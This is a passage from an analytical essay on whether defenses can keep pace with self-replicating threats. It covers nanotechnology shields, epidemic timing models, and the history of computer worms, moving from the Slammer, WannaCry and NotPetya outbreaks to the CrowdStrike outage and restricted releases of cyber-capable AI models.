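Kurzweil replied that autoimmune disease is no reason to go without an immune system, because people would not last long without one. He agreed that a shield could turn on its makers and said they would have to make sure it was "friendly", but he did not explain how.

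His reply shows that a defense can be worth having even if it sometimes kills the person it protects. But when one person's immune system fails, everyone else's keeps working. Evolution has also had hundreds of millions of years to eliminate bad designs. There would be only one planetary shield, so a single failure could be final. Drexler's trials in space would reveal some faults, but they could easily miss a fault that appears once in a thousand years.

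An immune system fights germs that a person meets every day, but a shield would guard against an attack that can happen only if someone is able to build hostile replicators and chooses to use them. Let *a* be the chance, over some period, that an attack would destroy an undefended biosphere, *s* the share of such attacks that a shield would stop, and *f* the chance that the shield itself would destroy the biosphere. The shield improves the odds of survival only if *a* × *s* is greater than *f*. In 2000, nobody could build the replicators, so *a* was practically zero. Kurzweil expected *a* to rise, while Joy thought *f* would be too high to accept. A shield deployed too early would add danger without preventing any, and one deployed too late could not stop a hidden attack.

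Machines that cannot copy themselves are less exposed to Joy's objection, because a faulty one cannot multiply into a catastrophe. But Freitas's monitors could be dangerous simply because there are so many of them. He proposed using about 100 billion to check every cell in a human body once a day. He also calculated that five trillion hostile machines could kill a person in one second by drilling through tissue. By his formula, a force fifty times smaller needs 2,500 times as long, so 100 billion monitors with the same size, fuel and tools as the attackers could kill the person they were guarding in about 42 minutes. A careful designer would leave out the fuel and tools, and such limits on equipment answer Joy better than Kurzweil's analogy does.

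Freitas and Merkle suggested a different comparison, to the way a city fights fires. Kitchen extinguishers handle small fires, sprinklers and fire engines handle larger ones, and aircraft drop retardant on burning forests. Most of this equipment sits idle until a fire starts. A shield built this way could have sensors everywhere but keep its weapons in depots under human control. It would be less likely to attack the biosphere by mistake, but its weapons might arrive too late if hostile machines were already hidden throughout the planet. Stopping Kurzweil's worst case would require having weapons everywhere in advance, and Joy's objection applies most strongly to that kind of shield.

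### Multipolar active shields

Even a shield that worked as designed could be dangerous if its owners used it to rule. Drexler expected the leading force to hold more concentrated power than anyone in history, and he relied on democratic institutions, with checks and balances and public scrutiny, to restrain it. Later work from the same circle, Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, doubts that any single power could hold a shield safely. Ambitious people would compete to control such a power, outsiders could extort its honest leaders, and rivals might start a war to prevent it from forming.

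The chapter instead proposes a multipolar active shield, with many parties each running a part of it. Each part would watch the public and the other parts. If one part went rogue, the others would need enough combined force to stop it. The shield could then enforce its rules without relying on any particular part being incorruptible.

Nuclear weapons are fairly easy to monitor because ordinary people have no private reason to handle uranium. Biological and nanotechnological weapons might come from small laboratories with general-purpose equipment, so inspectors would have to look much more closely, perhaps even inside homes. The Foresight Institute chapter proposes limiting this intrusion by encrypting the information that sensors collect and revealing it only when it meets criteria agreed in advance. The researcher Ben Garfinkel compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives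 but reveals nothing else about a bag's contents.

William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, built a prototype of such a system called ThinThread. It would have decrypted data about a person only after a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency canceled it and eventually used a system without those protections. Members of a multipolar shield would also have to make sure nobody was secretly reading the hidden data, even though they could not read it themselves. And they would have to trust the sensors, some of which might belong to an attacker.

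To enforce the rules, the parties would agree on an open design, test it in simulations and deploy it simultaneously. Any armed machine would carry a recorder, and its footage would become public after a delay, perhaps twenty years at first. An open design would let each party check what the others were deploying. But if every part of the shield used the same design, an attacker who found one flaw could defeat all of them. Drexler warned in 1986 that redundant parts are no use if they share a fatal error, and he recommended independent designs. A multipolar shield would therefore need common rules but separately designed machines, which would make it harder for the parties to verify one another's machines.

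The chapter offers no simple answer to the problem of deployment. A country able to deploy a restrained shield could also deploy an unrestrained one, and any such country might strike first for fear that another was about to. The United States and China would have to give up considerable military power for the balance to work. The chapter acknowledges "the great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover." It still argues for trying to build one, on the grounds that pervasive surveillance and robotic enforcement are likely to come anyway, with even fewer controls.

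## When defense can keep pace with a self-replicating threat

A shield works only if it acts before the replicators outgrow it. Kurzweil wanted defenses to stay a step ahead of the threat, or at most "a quick step behind". Joy expected them to be much further behind. He wrote in *Wired* that destructive uses of nanotechnology are far easier to create than constructive ones, and that nobody could build shields against genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "in the time frame of interest". He also thought the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication might come suddenly, which would leave defenders little warning.

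Joy made one claim about cost and another about timing. A society that takes a danger seriously can afford a defense that costs a thousand times as much as the attack, but the money is wasted if the defense arrives too late. Timing is also easier to quantify.

### A race measured in doublings

Suppose a threat has size *n* when defenders notice it, doubles every *d* days, and meets a working defense *r* days later. By then it has grown to *n* × 2^(*r*/*d*). For example, if doctors notice a disease at 100 cases and cases double every 3 days, there will be about 102,000 cases after 30 days and about 105 million after 60.

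Kurzweil's "quick step" has no fixed length in days, because threats double at different rates. Ten doublings multiply any threat by about a thousand, which takes a month for a disease that doubles about every three days but only 17 minutes for a nanomachine that copies itself in 100 seconds.

Growth depends only on the ratio of *r* to *d*, so doubling *d* helps exactly as much as halving *r*. If people slow the disease until cases double every 6 days, there will be 102,000 cases instead of 105 million when a defense arrives after 60 days. That is the same number as if the defense had arrived in 30 days without the slowdown.

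Earlier detection also gives defenders more time, but only a fixed amount. Detecting the disease at 10 cases instead of 100 saves 3.3 doublings, or ten days, which helps much more if the defense takes a month than if it takes a year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that better-planned wastewater testing networks could shorten detection times, although they would still miss some pathogens because of biased samples, incomplete reference databases and uneven coverage.

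A defense may arrive and still be too small. A threat of size *N* that doubles every *d* days grows by about 0.69 × *N*/*d* a day. If clinics can prevent 100,000 infections a day, they can stop this disease from growing only if they start before it reaches about 430,000 cases, 36 days after doctors notice it. Clinics with ten times the capacity would have only ten more days to start. Defenders who plan to respond after a threat appears therefore need most of their capacity in place beforehand.

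### Barriers and cures

Doubling *d* can be easier than it sounds. A disease's reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each case infects. If one round of infection takes *g* days, the doubling time *d* is *g* × ln 2 / ln *R*. A disease with an *R* of 3 and rounds of 5 days doubles about every 3.2 days. Measures that stop 42 percent of infections double that to 6.3 days. Measures that stop two-thirds of them bring *R* down to 1, and the outbreak stops growing.

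A good enough barrier to transmission ends a disease's exponential growth without any cure. If people rely on a cure alone, the disease keeps growing exponentially until the cure arrives, however quickly that happens. Some barriers, such as clean indoor air, also work against many diseases, so people can build them before they know which pathogen is coming.

Fire spreads much as a self-replicating threat does, and societies have mostly dealt with it through barriers. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, notes that as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building codes and surveillance. These measures make it harder for a fire to take hold, even though matches are as dangerous as ever. Nielsen thinks people could do the same for disease. He repeats an observation he attributes to Carl Shulman, that lab space built to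 contain dangerous airborne microbes costs within a small multiple of San Francisco real estate, both very roughly $1,000 per square foot. The comparison is slightly tongue-in-cheek and leaves out the cost of converting old buildings, but it suggests that a rich country could afford far stronger barriers if it had to.

Such barriers take years to build. Nielsen warns that our ability to defend ourselves does not automatically keep up with the discovery of new threats, because a society-wide response can go only as fast as the institutions involved. This supports Joy's view on timing if the threat is sudden, and Kurzweil's if people start building defenses early.

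In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt proposed that governments delay the misuse of biotechnology while they build systems to detect threats reliably and prevent nearly all infections. He made that last goal much more ambitious than reducing *R* to 1 because he expected that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would each be able to start a pandemic alone. Defenses that only just stopped an outbreak from growing would still let everyone infected by each release fall ill, and there might be many releases.

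### What the timing model leaves out

The formula overstates growth in the later stages. At its constant rate, in under 80 days the disease would infect more people than exist. A real epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, though by then it has done much of its damage. People also lengthen *d* before any official defense arrives, by avoiding crowds or unplugging infected computers.

Stealth has the opposite effect, because it raises *n*. If people spread a disease for weeks before they feel ill, it may reach most of a country before doctors notice it, and even a very short *r* would then save few people. Kurzweil's hidden nanomachines are an extreme case.

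Simultaneous releases also raise *n*. If an attacker infects people in 100 cities, and doctors in each city notice the disease only after 100 local cases, the response begins at 10,000 cases instead of 100. Defenders lose about 20 days, and a quarantine around one city no longer helps. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Esvelt described a terrorist releasing viruses at several airports. He compared this with the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing, without any deliberate release. He concluded that even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come much too late.

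The formula also applies only if the threat stays the same. If an attacker alters it after the defense arrives, the defenders have to stop the new version in time as well.

### Why attackers often start with an advantage

*Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, by Moulange, cites a study by the research institute RAND that found five asymmetries between attack and defense in biology, four of which favor the attacker. Pathogens spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines. A vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can also choose from more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of the same study, identifies resources as the one area that favors defenders, who have more money and better laboratories and can work in the open. That advantage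 may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

Cheap copying helps whichever side has less physical work left to do afterwards, and that is sometimes the defender. Once somebody has written a computer virus or published a pathogen's genome, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, which is why Joy feared knowledge more than materials. A software company can also send a repair to millions of computers just as cheaply. A vaccine's design is equally cheap to copy, but the doses still have to be made and delivered.

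Attackers also do not have to follow the safety rules that slow defenders down. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) lists laboratory validation, clinical testing and large-scale manufacturing among the steps between an AI-designed treatment and its use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, a constraint that attackers don't face. An attacker can use a program too unreliable for a hospital, even one that fails nine times out of ten. Governments can shorten some of this delay, for example by agreeing on emergency trials in advance, but a defense released without any testing may itself do harm.

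Self-replication makes a small release dangerous, but it also means that defenders can succeed without protecting everyone. If *R* is 3 and people mix evenly, fully protecting two-thirds of them stops the growth, because each case then infects only one other person on average. The other third can still catch the disease from a direct attack. Incomplete protection is a more serious problem for a power grid, where one break-in may be enough to cause a blackout. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an adversary needs only one overlooked flaw in critical infrastructure, while the defenders have to find and fix all of them.

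Finally, publishing a defense can help attackers. When a company releases a software fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who has not installed the fix. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a more general feedback, in which a defender's investment in AI raises the return on the attacker's. Defensive spending may at first reduce insecurity more than the same amount of offensive spending increases it, but this advantage can shrink as the defender spends more. The model compares only the next unit of spending on each side, so a defender whose advantage is shrinking may still be safer than before.

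### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Kurzweil and Joy both expected attackers and defenders to become far more capable. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides increase their investment together. Earlier scholars had often defined the balance as a fixed ratio, such as an attacker having to spend three dollars for each dollar spent on defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the amount invested.

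One example is the search for "zero days", flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is 1 − *D*/*N*, so the attacker can expect to hold *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) zero days. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero days. If each side finds 50, the number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 when each side finds 90, and to none when each finds all 100.

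Garfinkel and Dafoe used the term "offensive-then-defensive scaling" for cases where growing effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Once both search a lot, the defender has repaired almost everything the attacker can find. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole front.

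The pattern depends on whether the defender can cover everything, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that this is possible in missile defense. Interceptors sometimes miss, and they would get in each other's way long before there were enough of them to cover the sky. If each interceptor stops a missile 90 percent of the time, then on average one missile gets through when each side launches ten, and a hundred get through when each side launches a thousand.

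Joy's historical evidence against shields was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that even a local defense would let a few percent of the missiles through. Missile defense is a poor guide to software because growth on both sides seems to favor the missile attacker. It is also a poor guide to epidemics. A few percent of a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities, but a barrier that lets through 5 percent of infections cuts an *R* of 3 to 0.15, and the outbreak soon dies out.

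The software example can also make defenders look safer than they are. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has slightly less than one zero day on average. But the attacker has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one flaw the defender missed, and a self-replicating program may need only one. In that case the defender gains little until the search is almost complete.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to future work. Their model also has only one round, so no new flaws appear and nothing has time to spread. They suspected that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not examined this in depth.

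### Tests of the scaling argument since 2025

More recent models do include time, and one gives a different result. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats a system's flaws as a queue that new ones keep joining. When AI makes both attack and defense four times as fast, the long-run size of the queue does not change. Flaws leave the queue faster, but new ones also arrive faster, so defenders never catch up. When only attackers use AI, the queue grows substantially. Garfinkel and Dafoe's defenders eventually win because they work through a fixed stock of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves thought that automated tools would decisively favor defense in the long run only if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

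*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who attract other attackers, so that attacks multiply. The expected number of exploits stays finite only while that attraction is below a limit, much as an epidemic stays small only while *R* is below 1. The limit depends on either the rate at which defenders discover flaws or the margin by which repairs outpace new flaws, whichever is smaller. If repair is the bottleneck, an AI that only finds flaws will not raise the limit.

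*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also favors combining prevention, which makes a break-in less likely, with faster response, which shortens it. In one simulation, a defender who could invest in both deterred the attacker at a cost of 2.58 units, compared with 3.40 for one who could not speed up repairs. When attacks were cheapest, the best plan put all the additional money into response. This supports Kurzweil's emphasis on rapid response in a world of cheap attacks, but only if victims can recover from a break-in, and a destroyed biosphere could not recover.

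Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept the scaling argument for large technology companies but dispute that it applies to most others, because it assumes that defenders will invest. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had trained any staff in cybersecurity during the previous year. Such firms had been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI removes that protection by making attacks cheaper. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if the defender still finds 10 of 100 flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10 to finding 90, the expected number of zero days (flaws that only the attacker has found) rises from 9 to 81.

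Contests between AI systems have been less one-sided. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on competitions in which AI agents attacked each other's computers while defending their own. When the defending agents had to keep their services running, the difference between their success and the attackers' was not statistically significant. This does not prove that the two sides were equal, and the result covers only agents from 2025. The agents also all started defending immediately, unlike most of Murphy and Stone's businesses.

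Even a defender who invests in better technology may not be able to keep up with a biological threat. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable protein predictor might not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Repairing a software flaw usually takes less work than curing a disease, so the same progress in AI could favor defenders in software and attackers in biology.

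Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that people have used "balance" to mean the incentive to attack, the amount of damage, and the cost or difficulty of each side's work. He thinks asking how to push the balance toward defense is more useful than asking which side it favors. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. In the timing model, the balance can also change from one week to the next, so it describes a particular threat and defense at a particular time rather than technology in general.

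A software flaw can favor attackers at one stage and defenders at another. While only an attacker knows about it, no one else can repair it. On the day the software's maker publishes a repair, firms that install it at once are safe, but those that wait are in more danger than before, because every other attacker can now learn about the flaw. Once nearly everyone has installed the repair, the flaw is of very little use to an attacker.

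## Computer viruses as the precedent for defense

Computer viruses provide evidence about this race as well as models do, because people have been fighting these artificial self-replicators since the 1980s. In October 2000, Kurzweil called the virus a "test case" and took "a small measure of comfort" from it. When viruses first appeared, many people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they infected. Viruses did grow more sophisticated, but an "immune system" of defensive software developed in response, and the networks kept running. Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers and communication links.

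Kurzweil repeated and extended the argument in 2003, when he told Congress that viruses remained "at a nuisance level" even though the software industry was unregulated and did not certify its practitioners. In his view, programmers had controlled viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available, and attempts to restrict it would have slowed every response. The defense had grown out of separate responses to each new virus, without an overall design, and he expected a defense against nanotechnology to develop in the same way.

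Kurzweil thought the obvious objection to this precedent, that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, made his case stronger. He reasoned that more people are willing to write a virus that only destroys files, and that society is fairly relaxed about stopping them. In a panel discussion, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he predicted that the response to lethal self-replicators would be "hundreds of times more intense" and that defenders would probably do even better against them.

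Fewer people would release a plague than a nuisance, but Joy feared that one person would be enough. A frightened society will spend far more on defense, but the money may come too late if the fear begins only after the first attack. Antivirus programmers learned from early viruses that did little harm. Kurzweil also told Congress that it was too soon to develop specific defenses against nanotechnology, just as it would have been too soon to write antivirus software before the first virus. Waiting is reasonable if the first hostile replicator is mild.

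### The tenth of one percent

Kurzweil gave no source or calculation for his figure. By 2003 he said only that the damage was "a small fraction" of the benefit. In a lecture published three years later, Kurzweil (2006) acknowledged billions of dollars of damage and called the benefit "hundreds of times greater". The original figure implied a benefit more than a thousand times greater, so he had weakened the claim without explaining why.

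Estimates from the time do not support the original figure. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, reproduces estimates from the consulting firm Computer Economics that worldwide damage from major virus attacks rose from $0.5 billion in 1995 to $17.1 billion in 2000. If $17.1 billion was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks, that benefit was more than $17.1 trillion in 2000, about half the output of the world economy. A benefit 300 times the damage would be about $5 trillion, which is more plausible.

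The damage estimates are themselves doubtful. Cashell and colleagues compared figures from Computer Economics with those of a British firm, Mi2g, for the same outbreaks, in billions of dollars:

| Outbreak | Year | Mi2g | Computer Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Love Bug | 2000 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Code Red | 2001 | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| Klez | 2002 | 14.89 | 0.75 |
| Slammer | 2003 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
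| SoBig | 2003 | 30.91 | 1.10 |

The firms nearly agree on four of the outbreaks but differ by a factor of 28 on SoBig. Both sold security services, and outsiders could not examine their models. Victims could not supply much better numbers. In a 2003 survey of 530 American organizations, 75 percent reported financial losses from computer crime, but only 47 percent could say how large they were. Companies also had good reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits and falling share prices. With data this poor, Kurzweil had no sound basis for his figure, though nobody could have refuted it.

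The damage from viruses did not decline as defenses matured. InformationWeek's *Losses From Viruses Reach 5-Year High Swell* (2004) cites a Computer Economics projection of $17.5 billion in losses for 2004, slightly above the record set in 2000. Companies admitted at the time that they had not improved their antivirus defenses in the past year.

The White House's later *CEA Report* estimates that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, which Insurance Journal (2018) gives as 0.31 to 0.58 percent of GDP. At Kurzweil's original ratio, the benefit would have to be at least three to six times American GDP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because the estimate includes thefts and sabotage that involved no self-replicating program. But the White House economists also give a reason to doubt his praise for an unregulated industry.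 A company with poor security exposes its customers and suppliers as well as itself, and it spends too little on protection because it does not pay for their losses.

Even an accurate ratio would be of little use for judging rare disasters. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Donelan (2004) reported that researchers Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson put the damage from a worst-case attack at $52 billion to $103 billion. One such attack would cost three to six times as much as all the viruses of 2000. The average loss in earlier years is no guide to a danger that could end civilization.

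### From a captured sample to a cure

Around 2000, antivirus programs relied mainly on signatures, which are short sequences of code that occur in every copy of a particular virus and almost never in ordinary programs. An analyst studied each new virus and chose a signature, which customers later received in an update. A scanner that used signatures alone could therefore recognize only viruses that analysts had already studied.

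The programs also used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to detect unfamiliar viruses. IBM's software kept a compact fingerprint of every program on a computer. If a program changed, the software tried to recover the original from the altered version. Recovery usually works after an infection, because most viruses leave the host program intact, but not after a normal update, which discards parts of the old version. In laboratory tests, the method caught more than 99 percent of infections by viruses of this kind. A second heuristic was trained to recognize features that many viruses share, and it detected about 85 percent of unfamiliar viruses in early tests.

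According to Bussa, in *The Future of Fighting Viruses*, the IBM researcher David Chess proposed automating the rest of the process in 1991. His colleague Kephart, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, still considered viruses a "relatively manageable nuisance" but expected them to spread much faster as more computers became connected. In 1997 a virus typically took several months to spread around the world, about as long as users took to update their software. Defenders were keeping up partly because viruses spread slowly. To prepare for faster viruses, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1997) proposed taking people out of the response in *Blueprint for a computer immune system*.

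In the system that IBM and the antivirus company Symantec built, software on the customer's computer isolated a sample of anything suspicious and sent it to the customer's own administrator, who could remove confidential material. A gateway then checked whether the system had already received the sample. If not, a central laboratory ran it on an isolated machine stocked with decoy programs and tried to get it to infect them. The laboratory's computers compared the infected decoys with clean copies to determine how the virus attached itself and which parts of it never varied. They chose a signature from those parts, tested it, and sent it back with instructions for removing the virus. The administrator could then distribute the cure to every machine in the organization. If any step failed, a human analyst took over.

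The laboratory's part took less than two minutes for most viruses that infect programs and about five for those that infect documents. The designers expected an organization to update 1,000 computers in less than half an hour, and customers elsewhere to download the cure within hours. They also worried about false alarms, which they compared to autoimmune disease. Before releasing a signature, the system checked it against about 20,000 ordinary programs to make sure it would not flag them as infected.

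Redmond Channel Partner's *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System* (1999) reported the plans Symantec announced in May 1999. The first commercial product followed in October 2000, the month of Kurzweil's article, so his term "immune system" was by then also the name of a product. Its history does not fit his claim that the defense grew without a design, because IBM spent most of a decade preparing for fast viruses that had not yet arrived. This supports building defenses early, which Kurzweil also wanted, but gives little reason to expect that they will appear by themselves.

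Bussa identified several weaknesses. Removing a virus does not bring back the files it has destroyed. A single analysis center was also an obvious target. And defenders often had time to study a new kind of virus because its author had given it to antivirus companies first, which terrorists are unlikely to do.

### Slammer

On January 25, 2003, a program called Slammer spread across the internet. It was a worm, so it moved between computers without anyone opening a file. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Infections by Code Red, a major worm of 2001, had doubled about every 37 minutes.

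IBM's laboratory could not have kept up with Slammer. At the worm's initial rate, infections would have doubled about 14 times during a two-minute analysis, turning one infected computer into nearly 18,000 before a cure could be sent to customers. Human operators were slower. Many were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but saved hardly any computers, because Slammer had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against such worms have to be automatic.

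Defenders already had a repair for the flaw, which Microsoft had released the previous July. Six months later, at least 75,000 computers still did not have it, so Kurzweil's defenders were far behind in installing the repair even though they had developed it well ahead of time.

The Slammer worm caused flight cancellations and cash machine outages, but it carried no instructions to destroy anything. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far more severe if it had. Kurzweil testified about the "nuisance level" of viruses ten weeks after the worm struck. In his 2006 lecture he pointed out that nobody had taken the internet down for even a few seconds. That was true of the network as a whole, but the damage was small partly because Slammer's author had left out destructive instructions.

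Slow viruses also had a natural limit. Kephart and colleagues noted that about 15 percent of known viruses ruined the programs they infected, and that users noticed these too soon for any of them to spread successfully. This limit doesn't apply to a worm that finishes spreading in ten minutes, because it can do all its damage before anyone reacts.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry worm, which began spreading on May 12, 2017, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The risk-modeling firm Cyence estimated the losses at about $4 billion. They would have been higher if the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had not found a way to switch the worm off on the first day. In England, the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the service estimated that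 about 19,000 appointments were canceled.

NotPetya followed on June 27. It looked like another ransomware attack, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread from Ukraine to multinational companies, and it could reach patched computers if others on the same network were unpatched. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Several governments, including those of the United States and Britain, blamed the Russian military. In 2000 Kurzweil had been thinking mainly of individual virus writers, not states with professional teams.

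Even so, NotPetya does not refute Kurzweil's cost figure. World output in 2017 was about $80 trillion. If computers and networks accounted for a tenth of it, NotPetya, one of the costliest worms on record, destroyed roughly an eighth of 1 percent of their benefit that year. That is slightly more than the limit Kurzweil gave, and he expected the damage to be "much less" than that limit, but most years have had no worm as destructive. His claim that society could bear the damage from self-replicating programs has held up better than his claim that defenders respond quickly.

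### Hospitals

Kurzweil told Congress in 2003 that lives already depended on some software, such as the software that monitored patients in intensive care. Hospitals are therefore the nearest thing to a test of his prediction that lethal threats would draw a far stronger response.

Criminals have repeatedly attacked hospitals with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that such attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021. They compared death rates at attacked hospitals with those at other hospitals, so the estimate does not identify individual victims. It also leaves out younger patients.

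The response has been stronger than for an ordinary nuisance, but not hundreds of times stronger. Since 2023, American regulators have been able to reject a new medical device if its maker has no plan for fixing security flaws. The rule is useful, but it leaves older devices in service, and Kurzweil had praised the absence of this kind of regulation. In February 2024, criminals still disrupted prescriptions and payments across the country by attacking one company, Change Healthcare.

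Most ransomware crews choose their victims and break in by hand, so these cases are weak evidence about self-replicators. The deaths are also scattered and hard to see, whereas Kurzweil was predicting the response to mass killing, and governments might well react to that with much greater force. Still, the hospital cases suggest that a threat has to kill many people visibly before governments respond as he expected.

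### A defense that disabled its hosts

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, banks and hospitals had to stop work. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. There was no attacker, yet the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, more than four times either estimate of the damage from Slammer.

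The failure was the kind of autoimmune reaction Joy feared in a nanotechnological shield. It also resulted from the speed that makes such a defense useful. CrowdStrike's software had deep access to its customers' machines to stop intruders, and the company sent some updates to everyone at once because new threats move quickly. Afterwards, it promised to release such updates in stages. A staged release limits the damage from a mistake, but a worm like Slammer could finish spreading while the first group of customers was still testing the update.

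### What defenders can do with computers but not with people

Defenders could recover from all these episodes because they were protecting machines. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's victims, lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network. According to a 2018 account in *Wired*, it rebuilt the network from one surviving copy in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the worm arrived. The company reinstalled some 45,000 computers in about ten days. A person who dies can't be restored from a backup. People can be quarantined, but that is much harder to bear than unplugging a computer, and they still have to breathe air that may carry a pathogen.

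A software patch also removes the flaw from any computer that installs it. A vaccine only trains the immune system, which varies from person to person, and no one can rewrite the vulnerable cells of an entire population.

The central step of IBM's system has no human equivalent either. Its laboratory deliberately infected decoys, watched what happened, tested the cure on them and erased them. Researchers can do something similar with cell cultures and animals, but those are imperfect substitutes for people. Kurzweil told Congress that researchers could not test defenses against bioterrorist agents on humans, and that medical regulation slowed defenders at every step while "a bioterrorist does not need to put his 'innovations' through the FDA." He admitted that he was less confident about biotechnology than about software, and he wanted to streamline the rules and invest much more in antiviral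 drugs.

But medicine has stricter rules largely because its mistakes are harder to undo. Software companies can release an uncertified antivirus update because they can usually withdraw it and restart the machines. Kurzweil credited this freedom for the success of antivirus software, but it depends on mistakes being easy to undo, so lighter regulation would not give medicine the same advantage.

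Defenders of people have some advantages over defenders of computers. Copies of the same program share the same flaw, whereas people vary in their resistance to a disease. Diseases also spread far more slowly than worms. A disease that doubles every three days takes six weeks to go through the 14 doublings that Slammer could complete in two minutes. Measured in doublings, a treatment that reached everyone within six weeks would be as quick as IBM's laboratory. Defenders would have neither advantage against nanomachines that copied themselves every 100 seconds, which could double 14 times in under 25 minutes, and they could not restore victims the way they can restore computers, by reinstalling software.

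### Letting defenders go first

AI has made it easier for whoever has the better model to find flaws in software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how well models carry out cyber tasks on their own. In May 2026, it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that their performance was ahead of the trend since 2024. The models improve within months, much faster than hospitals replace equipment such as scanners, which may stay in use for a decade.

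Two developers responded by restricting access to their models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders.

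This resembles the Foresight Guidelines, which would have let anyone have the products of nanotechnology but restricted the tools to responsible developers. It is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's view that open knowledge had favored the defenders. In 2006 he counted virus writers' and defenders' equal access to tools as part of the system's success. Equal access was less dangerous when an attacker also needed rare skill. A model that can find and exploit flaws by itself supplies that skill too, so the case for giving defenders the tool first is now stronger.

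In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a program with 100 flaws, if the attacker and defender each find 50, the attacker can expect to hold 25 zero days. Giving the defender a head start with an AI model could cut that to 5, if the defender has found and repaired 90 flaws by the time the attacker finds 50. The advantage lasts only until attackers steal the model or obtain a similar one from another developer. Relying on this head start also assumes that the model will not act against its developer's intentions.

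In that example, the defender repairs every flaw as soon as it is found, but real organizations are much slower. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after repairs became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Signs of widespread attacks on such flaws typically appeared about five days after the flaws were listed in CVE, a public database. Slammer and WannaCry had exploited the same delay. These figures predate the restricted releases of 2026, but they show that patching was too slow even before AI made flaws easier to find.

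AI can also help write and test repairs. Companies still have reasons to hesitate before installing them, as CrowdStrike's customers learned, and many small firms have nobody to do the work. A head start therefore most helps the makers of widely used software and customers whose machines update automatically. A hospital whose equipment no longer receives updates gains very little, and attackers may learn where to look from each published repair for a related product.

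## Biodefense since 2001

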